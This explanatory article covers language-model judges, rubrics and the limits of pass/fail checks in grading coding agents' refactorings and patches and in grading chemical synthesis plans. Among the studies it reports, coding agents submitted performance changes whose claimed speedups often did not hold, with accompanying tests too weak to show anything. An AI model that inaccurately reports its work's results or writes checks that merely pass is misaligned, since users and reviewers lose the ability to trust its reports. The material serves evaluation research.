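# Language models as graders of open-ended technical solutions, and why pass/fail checks are not enough

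## What a language-model judge is and what it grades

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the work of another AI system. Evaluators use these judges when a task has many acceptable answers of unequal quality, so nobody can write an answer key, and when there are too many answers for experts to read. The judge receives the task, an answer and usually written guidance on what a good answer looks like, and returns a verdict or a score. The practice spread in 2023 as a way to grade chatbot replies and summaries. Evaluators now also use it for technical work, including changes to large codebases.

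### One task, several working solutions

Programmers often refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Suppose one file in a program contains its own buffer (code that holds data briefly while the program processes it), and other parts of the program need the same thing. A developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code on its own, to move the buffer into a shared package. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a case like this to instruct its judge.

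Imagine three agents take the job. One creates a package called buffer_writer, moves the code there and deletes the old copy. Another does the same, but calls the package bufpool and puts it in a different folder. The third also creates a shared package, but leaves the old buffer where it was. The program runs as before whichever change the developer accepts. The choice of folder hardly matters here, so the two agents that deleted the old copy did equally good work. The third agent made things worse, because the program now has an extra copy to maintain and a bug fix in one copy won't reach the other.

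Most software projects have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. In SWE Atlas, a script runs the suite before and after the agent's change. The change fails if a relevant test that used to pass now fails, if hidden tests for the new code fail, or if the agent edited the test files. A pass is useful because it means the agent preserved the behaviour that the tests cover and built the interface that they call. But leftover code doesn't alter behaviour, so all three buffer solutions would pass. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas*, the benchmark's public results page, reports that agents commonly leave such code behind, and that far more of their changes pass the tests than meet the experts' other requirements.

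### Checks, rubrics and two meanings of "validity"

Each of the buffer changes is an open-ended technical solution, meaning one answer to a technical task that has many acceptable answers. Other examples are a route for synthesising a chemical and a design for a machine part. The test suite is a validity check, which is an automatic yes/no test of a solution. "Validity" here means only that the solution works in whatever sense the check covers.

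People who study exams use "validity" differently. Measurement validity is how well a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written answers in law, says a score should reflect the skill that the task is meant to test and should not change with irrelevant features such as length or style. A validity check can work perfectly while measurement validity is low. If an agent passed every test on every refactoring task but left old code everywhere, each pass would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent refactors like a competent engineer. Reliability, which is how little a score changes with the grader, the run or the occasion, doesn't guarantee measurement validity either, because a reliable judge can make the same mistake every time.

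To grade what the tests miss, evaluators write a rubric, a list of what a good solution must contain or avoid, with points or levels. Each item is called a criterion. One SWE Atlas task asks the agent to move the code that deletes a customer's web domain out of a larger component and into its own function. The criteria require, among other things, that the new function exist, that the old component call it, that the function schedule the deletion job, and that the agent remove four imports (references to other code) that the component no longer needs. Negative criteria describe faults instead. One applies if the agent removed the deletion feature instead of moving it.

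Scale AI, the company behind the SWE Atlas benchmark, sorts the refactoring criteria into four categories: the restructuring itself, the removal of leftovers, harmful changes, and documentation. Evaluators can report a score for each category. The documentation criteria only add information. All the others are must-have criteria, so a solution that misses one fails the task. On average, a refactoring task has 17.4 criteria and about 18 tests.

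### Three forms of judging

Evaluators can put the question to a judge in several ways, and the choice affects what the resulting score means.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a task and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie, often with an explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language-model judges and relied heavily on this form. It is easy to set up because nobody has to define quality in advance. But comparing every pair among *n* answers takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten answers and 1,225 for fifty. The order of the answers can also sway the judge, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

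A more basic limit is that the verdict is relative. Given two bad refactorings, the judge may still pick a winner, and the developer learns nothing about whether to accept either. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) add, in the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, that evaluators sometimes have no second answer to compare, or need a finer scale than better and worse. Good evidence does support pairwise comparison for ranking, though. Nagl describes a study in which practising attorneys graded legal answers of three quality levels. Their pairwise choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. The setting favoured comparison, because the researchers had created the levels by prompting a model and every aspect of quality rose or fell together. Real solutions are more mixed, and one refactoring may have the cleaner structure while another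 has the better documentation.

The second form, reference-based judging, gives the judge an expert's solution to compare with the answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge receives the task, the reference solution and the candidate's solution, but no information about who or what the candidate is. It scores the solution on ten dimensions, such as whether the result is correct and whether the answer identifies the right issues. A solution needs 50 of 100 raw points to pass. The case studies in *CodeTaste* (2026), a benchmark for refactoring, apply the same idea to code. A model compares two agents' changes with the real refactoring and assesses how much of it each agent achieved.

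A reference helps most when the judge might get the problem wrong on its own, but it also ties the judge to one way of solving the problem. Nagl reports that the BenGER judge and the human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results that a candidate had reached by different reasoning from the reference. In the buffer task, a judge whose reference uses the buffer_writer package might mark down the equally good bufpool version.

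In rubric-based judging, the judge grades against written criteria. In SWE Atlas, the judge receives the refactoring task, the agent's change as a list of added and removed lines, and one criterion. It returns YES or NO with a written justification. Its instructions are to check only whether the change meets the criterion and to leave aside its own opinion of the work's quality. If the criterion is that the agent moved the local buffer into a shared package, both agents that deleted the old copy get a YES and the agent that kept it gets a NO. The judge must also treat a folder mentioned after "such as" as only an example, so the agent that chose another location should not get a NO for that choice.

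Rubrics can use numeric scores instead of yes/no items. In *SaaSBench* (2026), agents build business software. The judge receives a rubric and a piece of evidence, such as a code listing, a server's reply or a screenshot of a page, and returns a number up to a stated maximum with a brief reason. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes/no statement. It treats a single overall grade as a forerunner of both.

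The forms often overlap. BenGER's judge has general criteria as well as a reference, and an evaluator can also give a rubric to a judge that compares two answers. In each case, the rubric adds an explicit standard that someone other than the judge has chosen and that a reader can dispute item by item.

### From counting words to checking criteria

Automatic grading of open text is older than language-model judges. BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) compare a machine's text with one or more human-written references and count the words and phrases they share. The simplest version of ROUGE is the fraction of the reference's words that also appear in the machine's text. If the reference is "move the buffer into a shared package", the advice "put that helper in one common module" scores zero out of seven although it means much the same, while "Never move the buffer into a shared package" scores seven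 out of seven although it means the opposite.

Summaries of the same news article tend to share vocabulary, so word counts were somewhat informative on that task, but less than researchers had hoped. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared several metrics with human ratings of summaries using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the two orders are uncorrelated. Three versions of ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, averaged between 0.17 and 0.21.

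Liu and colleagues proposed a judge instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of the task and a definition of one quality, such as coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model first wrote its own list of evaluation steps, then read the article and the summary and filled in a score. Whole-number scores bunched together, often at 3, which hid small differences between summaries. To spread them out, Liu and colleagues weighted each score by its probability:

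score = *p*(1) × 1 + *p*(2) × 2 + … + *p*(5) × 5

These probabilities were not available for GPT-4, so the method estimated them from the frequencies of scores in 20 sampled answers. If 12 samples gave a 3 and 8 gave a 4, the final score would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The method's scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, well above ROUGE's but far from full agreement.

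Zheng and colleagues tested judges on conversation in the same year. Their MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight areas, including writing, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. But the judges had obvious faults. When the researchers padded answers by repeating their lists in different words, two of the three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 gradings, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. These models are now more than three years old, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current judge errs. The mathematics result still shows why evaluators began to give judges more than a question and an answer.

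Since 2025, language-model judges have increasingly graded answers against rubrics written by experts. Chen and colleagues trace the change partly to training. By 2024, developers had shown that they could improve models on mathematics and code by rewarding answers that a program could verify, but many tasks had no such program. A single overall score also gave little information about why an answer had failed. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench and PRBench, two 2025 benchmarks in medicine and other professional fields, as examples of the more detailed approach. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints for each expert-level task. In law, Nagl finds that benchmarks and teaching tools have converged on a design in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a model applies it.

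Much of the appeal of language-model judges is that they save time and money. Experts write the criteria once, and a model can then apply them to any number of answers. In several of the comparisons by Dev and colleagues, a model with a rubric graded at least as accurately as people without expert training, for less than a thousandth of the time and money. Matching non-experts is a lower standard than matching experts, who are usually needed to grade technical work.

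### Why AI safety depends on these grades

Companies and governments want to know whether an AI system could help with something dangerous, escape human control or carry out AI research with little supervision. If a system fails a benchmark of easier tasks, evaluators have some reason to think it can't yet do these things. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that fewer and fewer benchmarks can still provide this evidence and that replacements keep getting more expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

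One response is to rely on tasks that a program can grade automatically, but those may give a skewed picture of AI progress. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, found signs of faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that developers had targeted these areas and that correctness there is easy to verify automatically. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check, such as choosing a research question or planning an experiment. The evaluation organisation METR faces a related problem in its work on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, and one aim in its *Progress Report* (2025) is to better understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities.

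Evaluators who want to measure the harder-to-check work directly need someone or something to grade it, and at the scale of modern testing the grader will often be a language model. A judge that is too strict can make a system with a dangerous skill look harmless, and one that is too lenient can lead a company to believe that an AI system is ready to do safety research it would do badly.

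## Where software tests pass and reviewers still object

Before adding a change to a program, programmers usually run the tests and have a colleague read the code. Comparing the two results shows how much the tests miss, and researchers have now made this comparison for hundreds of changes written by AI.

### How tests decide whether a patch passes

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents released in 2023, grades solutions by tests alone. Each problem starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, that has already been fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. It never sees the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should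 pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should keep passing, which guards against damage to the rest of the program. The agent solves the problem only if its patch passes every test.

The programmer who made the original fix wrote the tests to confirm that particular change, but the benchmark uses them to grade every other solution. A poor solution can therefore pass because no test covers its flaw (a false acceptance), and a good one can fail because a test checks for something the task didn't ask for (a false rejection).

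The errors can cancel out in the final score. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, of which 50 are good. If the tests fail 25 of the good patches and pass 25 of the poor ones, the pass rate is correct at 50%, but half of the verdicts are wrong. If the tests fail only 5 good patches and still pass 25 poor ones, more of the verdicts are correct, but the pass rate rises to 70%, which is 20 points too high. Someone has to read the patches to find out how often each error occurs.

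### Maintainers review patches that passed

METR did this in a March 2026 study using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems.

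The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as is normal for projects like these, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted each patch for merging into the project or asked for changes and gave the main reason. METR made the review a little easier for the agents by deleting their leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers lacked the automatic tools that normally check each change, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

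Reviewers can be inconsistent, and METR needed to know how often these four would turn down a change that was good enough. It therefore included 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before or more recently. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline:

adjusted score = share of problems with an acceptable patch ÷ 0.68

A model with acceptable patches for 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%, and the human fixes get 100%. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, and their unadjusted scores were 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on a little over half of the problems, while maintainers would have merged their patches for fewer than a quarter, or about a third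 after the adjustment.

The unadjusted gap is closer to what someone would see when submitting an agent's work to these projects, because the same strict reviewers would decide. The adjusted gap is the fairer comparison with human programmers. Reviewers' fussiness about the last details doesn't explain the gap, which remained when METR counted a patch as good if the maintainers thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met roughly that standard, but the agents' scores were still about half of their test scores.

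Some of the rejected patches had poor code quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the issue, so the tests had missed functional faults as well as poor code quality. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from its predecessor, but they also found more that passed the tests but didn't work as intended. Claude 4 Opus hardly raised the acceptance rate, though many of its patches failed only on code quality, where earlier models' patches had failed the tests. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

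METR also looked for false rejections. The maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem.

The study doesn't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. It tested only one benchmark with one agent setup, the models are now old, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes. METR found some sign that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When it included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the data don't show whether the gap was growing. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines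 on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes, where an agent has many more chances to write poor code.

### Writing the reviewers' demands down

METR's method takes a maintainer's time for every patch. SWE Atlas, which came out in May 2026, needs expert time mainly at the start, when software engineers write the rubrics. Its 284 tasks, which Raghavendra and colleagues built from 18 open-source projects, cover three kinds of work.

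| Kind of work | Tasks | Automatic check | Must-have criteria | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a codebase | 124 | None | Every required point, and none of the listed faults | 40.8% |
| Writing tests | 90 | New tests pass on working code and fail on broken code | All the behaviour that the tests should cover | 44.4% |
| Refactoring | 70 | Relevant existing tests and hidden new tests pass | Restructuring, removal of leftovers, no harmful changes | 48.6% |

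To pass, a solution must meet every must-have criterion and pass the automatic check, if there is one. An agent that writes tests must also submit an accurate list of them, and a judge checks the list.

The automatic check for test writing is a mutation check. A script runs the agent's tests on the working program, then replaces the code under test with a stub that does nothing and runs them again. Good tests should fail the second time. One task was to test the function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents. The stub for this function returned zero. GPT-5.4 had tested a mailbox whose messages the program had already seen, so its tests expected a result of zero and no changes to the mailbox, and they passed with the stub too. The experts' tests used mail that the function should mark as read, delete or move, so they failed with the stub.

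Without this kind of check, the tests would look fine because they run the right function and pass. Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that agents tested what a function should do but rarely what it should leave alone.

On refactoring, each of the eight models passed the tests on 60 to 80% of the tasks. The share of solutions that met all the must-have criteria was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower, depending on the model. For test writing, the gap between the mutation check and the criteria was about 10 to 15 points. The smaller gap makes sense because leftover code doesn't affect the refactoring tests, while the mutation check measures whether the agent's work does something useful.

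A task on k6, a load-testing tool, shows how tests and criteria can catch different faults in the same solution. The instructions asked for one new method to replace two old ones, and for the removal of an old method and the data it used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old code beside it. A hidden test failed because the new method reran the user's code on every call instead of returning a saved copy. If the method had returned the saved copy, the tests could have passed with all the old code still in place.

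Across all three kinds of work, GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Each passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. Scores generally fell as refactorings got larger, except for some very long ones that were mostly renaming. Even the best model often missed files that the experts' solution changed.

The newest models in these results are from spring 2026. On a subset of the tasks, each Claude Opus release between August 2025 and April 2026 did better than the one before, so current models probably score higher. Higher scores wouldn't necessarily close the gap between the pass rates for tests and for criteria, since both could rise together.

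The size of the gap also depends on how much the experts chose to demand. Raghavendra and colleagues tried to keep the demands reasonable by having three experts audit every task and removing criteria that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The METR study gives some independent evidence of a gap, since its maintainers had no rubric and still rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

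### Tests that reject good work

METR's maintainers found only one false rejection, but OpenAI found many more flawed tests by reviewing the problems most likely to have them. It selected 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

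The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, calls for diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The original fix included a function called get_annotation, which the tests load by name, but the problem description doesn't mention it. A correct solution that gives the function any other name fails before the tests check what its code does.

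In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. In one example from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once. The benchmark's description includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are flawed. METR's result is compatible with this. METR used a small sample and asked whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be too poor to merge.

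Unfair tests can also inflate scores, because they reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests required an option called edit_only that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from Django's release notes. A model that didn't remember the option could write an equally good solution and fail the tests.

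OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers, five for each suspect task, found 249.

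Many of these tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced. The audit also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. For 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, the engineers most often chose this as the main problem, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

The pass rate of the best models on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. On those tasks, it may have submitted incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch, or guessed or remembered requirements that it had no fair way to know.

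In 64% of refactoring tasks, the instructions in SWE Atlas specify the interface that the new code must provide, so the agent doesn't have to guess the names that the tests will use. This reduces false rejections, but it also takes some of the design decisions away from the agent, and those decisions partly determine how good a refactoring is.

### Merged changes that don't deliver

If tests make both kinds of error, one alternative is to treat the decisions of real projects as the correct answers. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works for changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful. They collected 1,262 such changes, which six coding agents had proposed to 582 public projects. The projects had merged 57% of the proposals that were no longer open. Performance suits this check because researchers can run the program with and without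 the change and measure the difference.

Of 30 merged changes tested with repeated runs on inputs of three sizes, 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed. Three others helped, but less than claimed. Of the remaining nine, six failed to bring a gain of at least 5%, and three slowed the program down.

Qi and colleagues also generated new tests to compare the programs' behaviour before and after each change. Fourteen of the 30 changes altered the program's behaviour in a way that the description didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or returned a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One change replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The new version was 4.8 times faster with 600 keys but 9% slower with four, the number in the agent's own test. It could also miss a key if someone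 had added the keys in descending order, a bug the project had to fix later.

The tests that the agents submitted with their changes would rarely have revealed any of this. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, the old code passed too, so passing was no evidence of an improvement. In another proposal from the collection, the agent's new test allowed a function 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old version took about 41 microseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

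Qi and colleagues found no association between acceptance and the kind of test that came with a change. A project's record of merging coding agents' work was a much better guide. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier proposals accepted 33% of these changes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Many changes also received little review. In the projects most welcoming to agents, no one other than the submitter had reviewed 97% of the merged changes by OpenAI's agent Codex.

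That makes the study better evidence against treating merges as an answer key than against expert review in general. METR's maintainers were paid to read each patch, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, while many of the merged changes here had no such reviewer. The researchers also didn't pick the 30 changes at random, but chose ones that altered tests and that they could rerun. Even a careful reviewer would struggle to tell from the code alone whether a program will run 5% faster.

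In a small experiment within the study, Qi and colleagues showed a language-model judge 40 pairs of changes and asked which change in each pair it would merge. Each pair had one merged and one rejected change by the same agent in the same project. The judge picked the merged change in 33 pairs, often because that change was easier to read or replaced existing code without adding new machinery. The changes were public, so the judge may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Even if it hadn't, the result shows only that the judge can predict what maintainers accept, and maintainers had accepted plenty of changes that didn't work as described.

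### Tasks without an automatic check

When code passes its tests but a reviewer objects to its performance, a measurement can settle the disagreement. Much of AI research offers no such measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of how well AI systems do work relevant to AI research. METR had mainly tracked the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

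METR used human judgement where it had no automatic check. One task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Usefulness is a demanding standard, since a competent design can still be of no use to a specialist team, but it is close to what METR wants to know about whether AI could take over part of its own kind of work.

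In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters for using language models as judges, because it suggests that a model may lack the skill to grade well. Philosophy is a hard case, though, and whether an agent deleted an old function is a much more definite question.

Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, Newsroom America reports. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks but told MIT Technology Review that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

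## Valid but poor solutions in chemistry, engineering design and mathematics

Testing a plan for making a molecule takes longer than running a new piece of code, because a chemist has to carry out the reactions. Researchers who develop software that produces these plans therefore depend on checks of the plan itself, and the usual check leaves out even more than a software test suite does.

### What counts as a "solved" synthesis

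Chemists make a complex molecule, such as a drug, from simpler ones through a series of reactions. They usually plan the series backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. They choose a final reaction that could form the target molecule, then do the same for each ingredient of that reaction until they reach materials they can buy. The finished plan is called a route, and most targets have many possible routes.

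Planning software works in a similar way. One model suggests reactions that could form a given molecule, and a search program decides which suggestions to pursue. By convention, the software has "solved" a target once it finds a route whose starting materials all appear in a catalogue of purchasable compounds. This test doesn't check whether the reactions would work. Morgunov and Batista (2025) therefore avoid the word "solved" in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* and use "stock-termination rate" for the share of targets that pass the test.

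Morgunov and Batista ran several planners on 190 targets, with a catalogue of about 300,000 compounds. A version of Retro*, a well-known search program, had the highest solve rate, 73.2%, but it found the benchmark's reference route for only 10% of the targets. Another route may be just as good, so they also looked at the routes themselves. One "solved" route reproduced a mistake in the reference route, a single step that combined seven ingredients, which isn't plausible chemistry. A newer planner avoided that step but got no credit because it didn't find a route to the catalogue. In other "solved" routes, part of a product didn't come from any of the ingredients.

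The solve rate also depends on choices that have little to do with chemistry. Catalogues of purchasable compounds differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand, and a larger catalogue makes a target easier to solve. Most search programs stop only when they reach compounds in the catalogue, so a high rate partly reflects that stopping rule. Comparing a route with a known synthesis avoids these problems, but it penalises new ideas. It even penalised some routes that differed from the reference only in being shorter, since they started from an intermediate that chemists can buy.

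### Four levels between a drawing and a synthesis

A route can fail at four levels. It is well-formed if every molecule in it has a possible structure and every atom in a product comes from an ingredient. It is connected if each step leads to the next and the whole route starts from purchasable materials. It is selective if each reaction changes only the intended part of the molecule, which is difficult when a molecule has several similar groups of atoms. It is executable if a chemist can find conditions under which every step yields enough product to continue. The "solved" test checks only whether a route is connected, so a route can pass without being well-formed.

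A round-trip check tests more than whether a synthesis route reaches purchasable materials. A second model predicts what each step's ingredients would produce, and the step passes if the predictions include the intended product. In *Solvent* (2026), four leading proprietary language models reached purchasable materials on 289 to 304 of 400 routes, but scored 11 to 16% on a round-trip check of whole routes.

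Those low scores probably exaggerate the problem, because good chemistry often fails this kind of check too. *Rachel* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version with two prediction models to reference routes from patents. Both models recovered the intended product for only 71.7% of the steps. If steps passed independently at that rate, only 19% of five-step routes would pass at every step. The two studies used different checks, so the comparison is rough.

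A judge can examine the chemistry more directly. In *Synthelite* (2025), a judge gave many routes from a conventional planner only 2 or 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though the test covered just eight targets. *ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter audit to its system of the same name, in which a language model plans routes using specialised chemistry software. A program first rejects any route whose structures it can't read or that never produces the target. Claude Opus 5 then passes or fails each step of the remaining routes and gives a reason. If it fails a step, the same model, in a fresh session, argues as strongly as it can that real chemistry could achieve that step. The route fails the audit only if this defence fails, but one indefensible step is enough, so every step is in effect a must-have criterion.

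Xie and colleagues used the audit to train and test a small open model on planning. The table gives the results for 40 targets. An audit pass means the system's top-ranked route passed.

| Version of the planner | Targets with a completed route | Audit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35 | 11 |
| After an alternative training method | 38 | 9 |
| After two of three training stages | 30 | 17 |
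| After all three training stages | 40 | 23 |

Judged only by completed routes, the alternative training method looked better than the two-stage version, but its routes passed the audit about half as often. The final version completed a route for every target, but 17 of its 40 first-choice routes still failed the audit. Training reduced the number of steps judged impossible in the audit from 27 to 7, but invented changes to a molecule's carbon skeleton fell only from 14 to 12.

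The gap is much smaller for stronger models. Xie and colleagues found that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra planned the routes, its first choice passed the audit for 97.9% of 190 targets. The "solved" test is still of some use for older planners. Retro* returned a route for 85.8% of those targets and passed the audit on 73.7%, so the judge accepted most of the routes it completed. On 30 recently approved drugs, however, it returned a route for 86.7% and passed the audit on only 53.3%.

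The audit verdicts are a model's opinions, and there is limited evidence that chemists share them. A researcher with a background in synthetic chemistry agreed with 57 of 59 verdicts, but could see each verdict and the model's reasons before deciding. The routes also covered only six targets.

Many of the faults were basic. GPT-5.6 Sol planned 1,250 routes, and 497 failed the audit. In 23% of the failures, carbon atoms appeared or vanished without explanation. In another 35%, the drawn product had atoms joined in the wrong places or a ring of the wrong size. Most of the rest contained a step with no known mechanism for turning the ingredients into the product.

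Even a route without such faults may not work in the laboratory. Chemists working with Xie and colleagues made two compounds that incorporate existing cancer drugs by modifying ReTRACE's plans. In one plan, an unprotected group of atoms would have interfered with a reaction, so the chemists protected it. The plan also joined two large pieces so late that the crowded molecule would have reacted poorly, so they moved that reaction to the beginning. These results suggest that the plans were useful starting points, but they don't show how often a plan would work as written.

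Experts' plans can fail in the laboratory too. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by one of the participating groups to make melonine, a plant compound with five rings. The group's key reaction failed because two parts of the molecule got in each other's way. The paper's planner, SynthEx, proposed a similar reaction with a change that should prevent the clash. The group considers this plausible, but no chemist has tried it yet.

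### What strategic quality adds

Suppose two routes to the same drug each have seven reactions, start from purchasable materials and yield 80% at every step. In the first, the reactions run one after another, so the overall yield is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. In the second, the chemist makes two halves of the molecule separately, in three steps each, and joins them with the seventh reaction. Each half goes through only four reactions, so the overall yield is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Both routes count as "solved" and could pass an audit of each step, but the second wastes much less material.

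Strategic quality is how good a plan is compared with other plans that would work, judged by its order of steps, trade-offs, risks and cost. A plan can consist of acceptable steps and still be poor or unfinished. In Rachel, a system built by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 chooses reactions one at a time, receives automatic feedback and can revise its overall plan. It completed a route to purchasable materials for 111 of 120 targets. When GPT-5.5's choices were replaced with simple rules, such as always taking the reaction that simplified the molecule most, the number fell to between 6 and 15. Every reaction available under these rules had passed Rachel's own checks, so the steps were still acceptable but rarely formed a complete route.

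To compare the quality of completed routes, Li and colleagues took 58 targets that Rachel and three other methods had all finished. A test for completion can't separate these routes because every one of them passes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 therefore acted as judges. Each read the four routes to a target without knowing which method had produced them, and scored every route from 1 to 10 on four questions:

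- Are the individual reactions chemically credible?
- Do the intermediates, the order of steps and the way the pieces come together form a coherent plan?
- Are the risks of unwanted reactions manageable?
- Does the route deserve a human chemist's review?

Both judges gave Rachel the highest average on the last question, though Opus 5 scored it only slightly above GPT-5.5 working without Rachel. On unwanted reactions, both judges scored Rachel slightly lower than GPT-5.5 alone. A chemist making a molecule with many sensitive groups might care more about that difference than about the overall score. No human experts graded the routes, so the ranking reflects only the two models' preferences.

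The best plan also depends on what the chemist values. While ReTRACE searches, a program scores its candidate routes separately from the audit:

score = 0.70 × feasibility + 0.15 × cost + 0.15 × greenness

Higher scores are better on every part, so a cheap route has a high cost score. When Xie and colleagues gave cost more weight for one target, a six-step route rose from eighth place to first, ahead of an eight-step route. The six-step route scored 0.035 higher on cost and 0.029 lower on feasibility. Leaving greenness aside, it trails by about 0.015 under the default weights (0.70 × 0.029 − 0.15 × 0.035) and leads once the weight on cost exceeds about 83% of the weight on feasibility. Neither ranking is wrong, since a laboratory with a tight budget might choose a different route from one with a tight deadline.

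Language models seem better at this kind of planning than at working out the individual reactions. *URSA* (Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose language models with specialised planners on new targets typical of drug designers' daily work. The language models could help with high-level strategy but were less reliable at solving the planning task.

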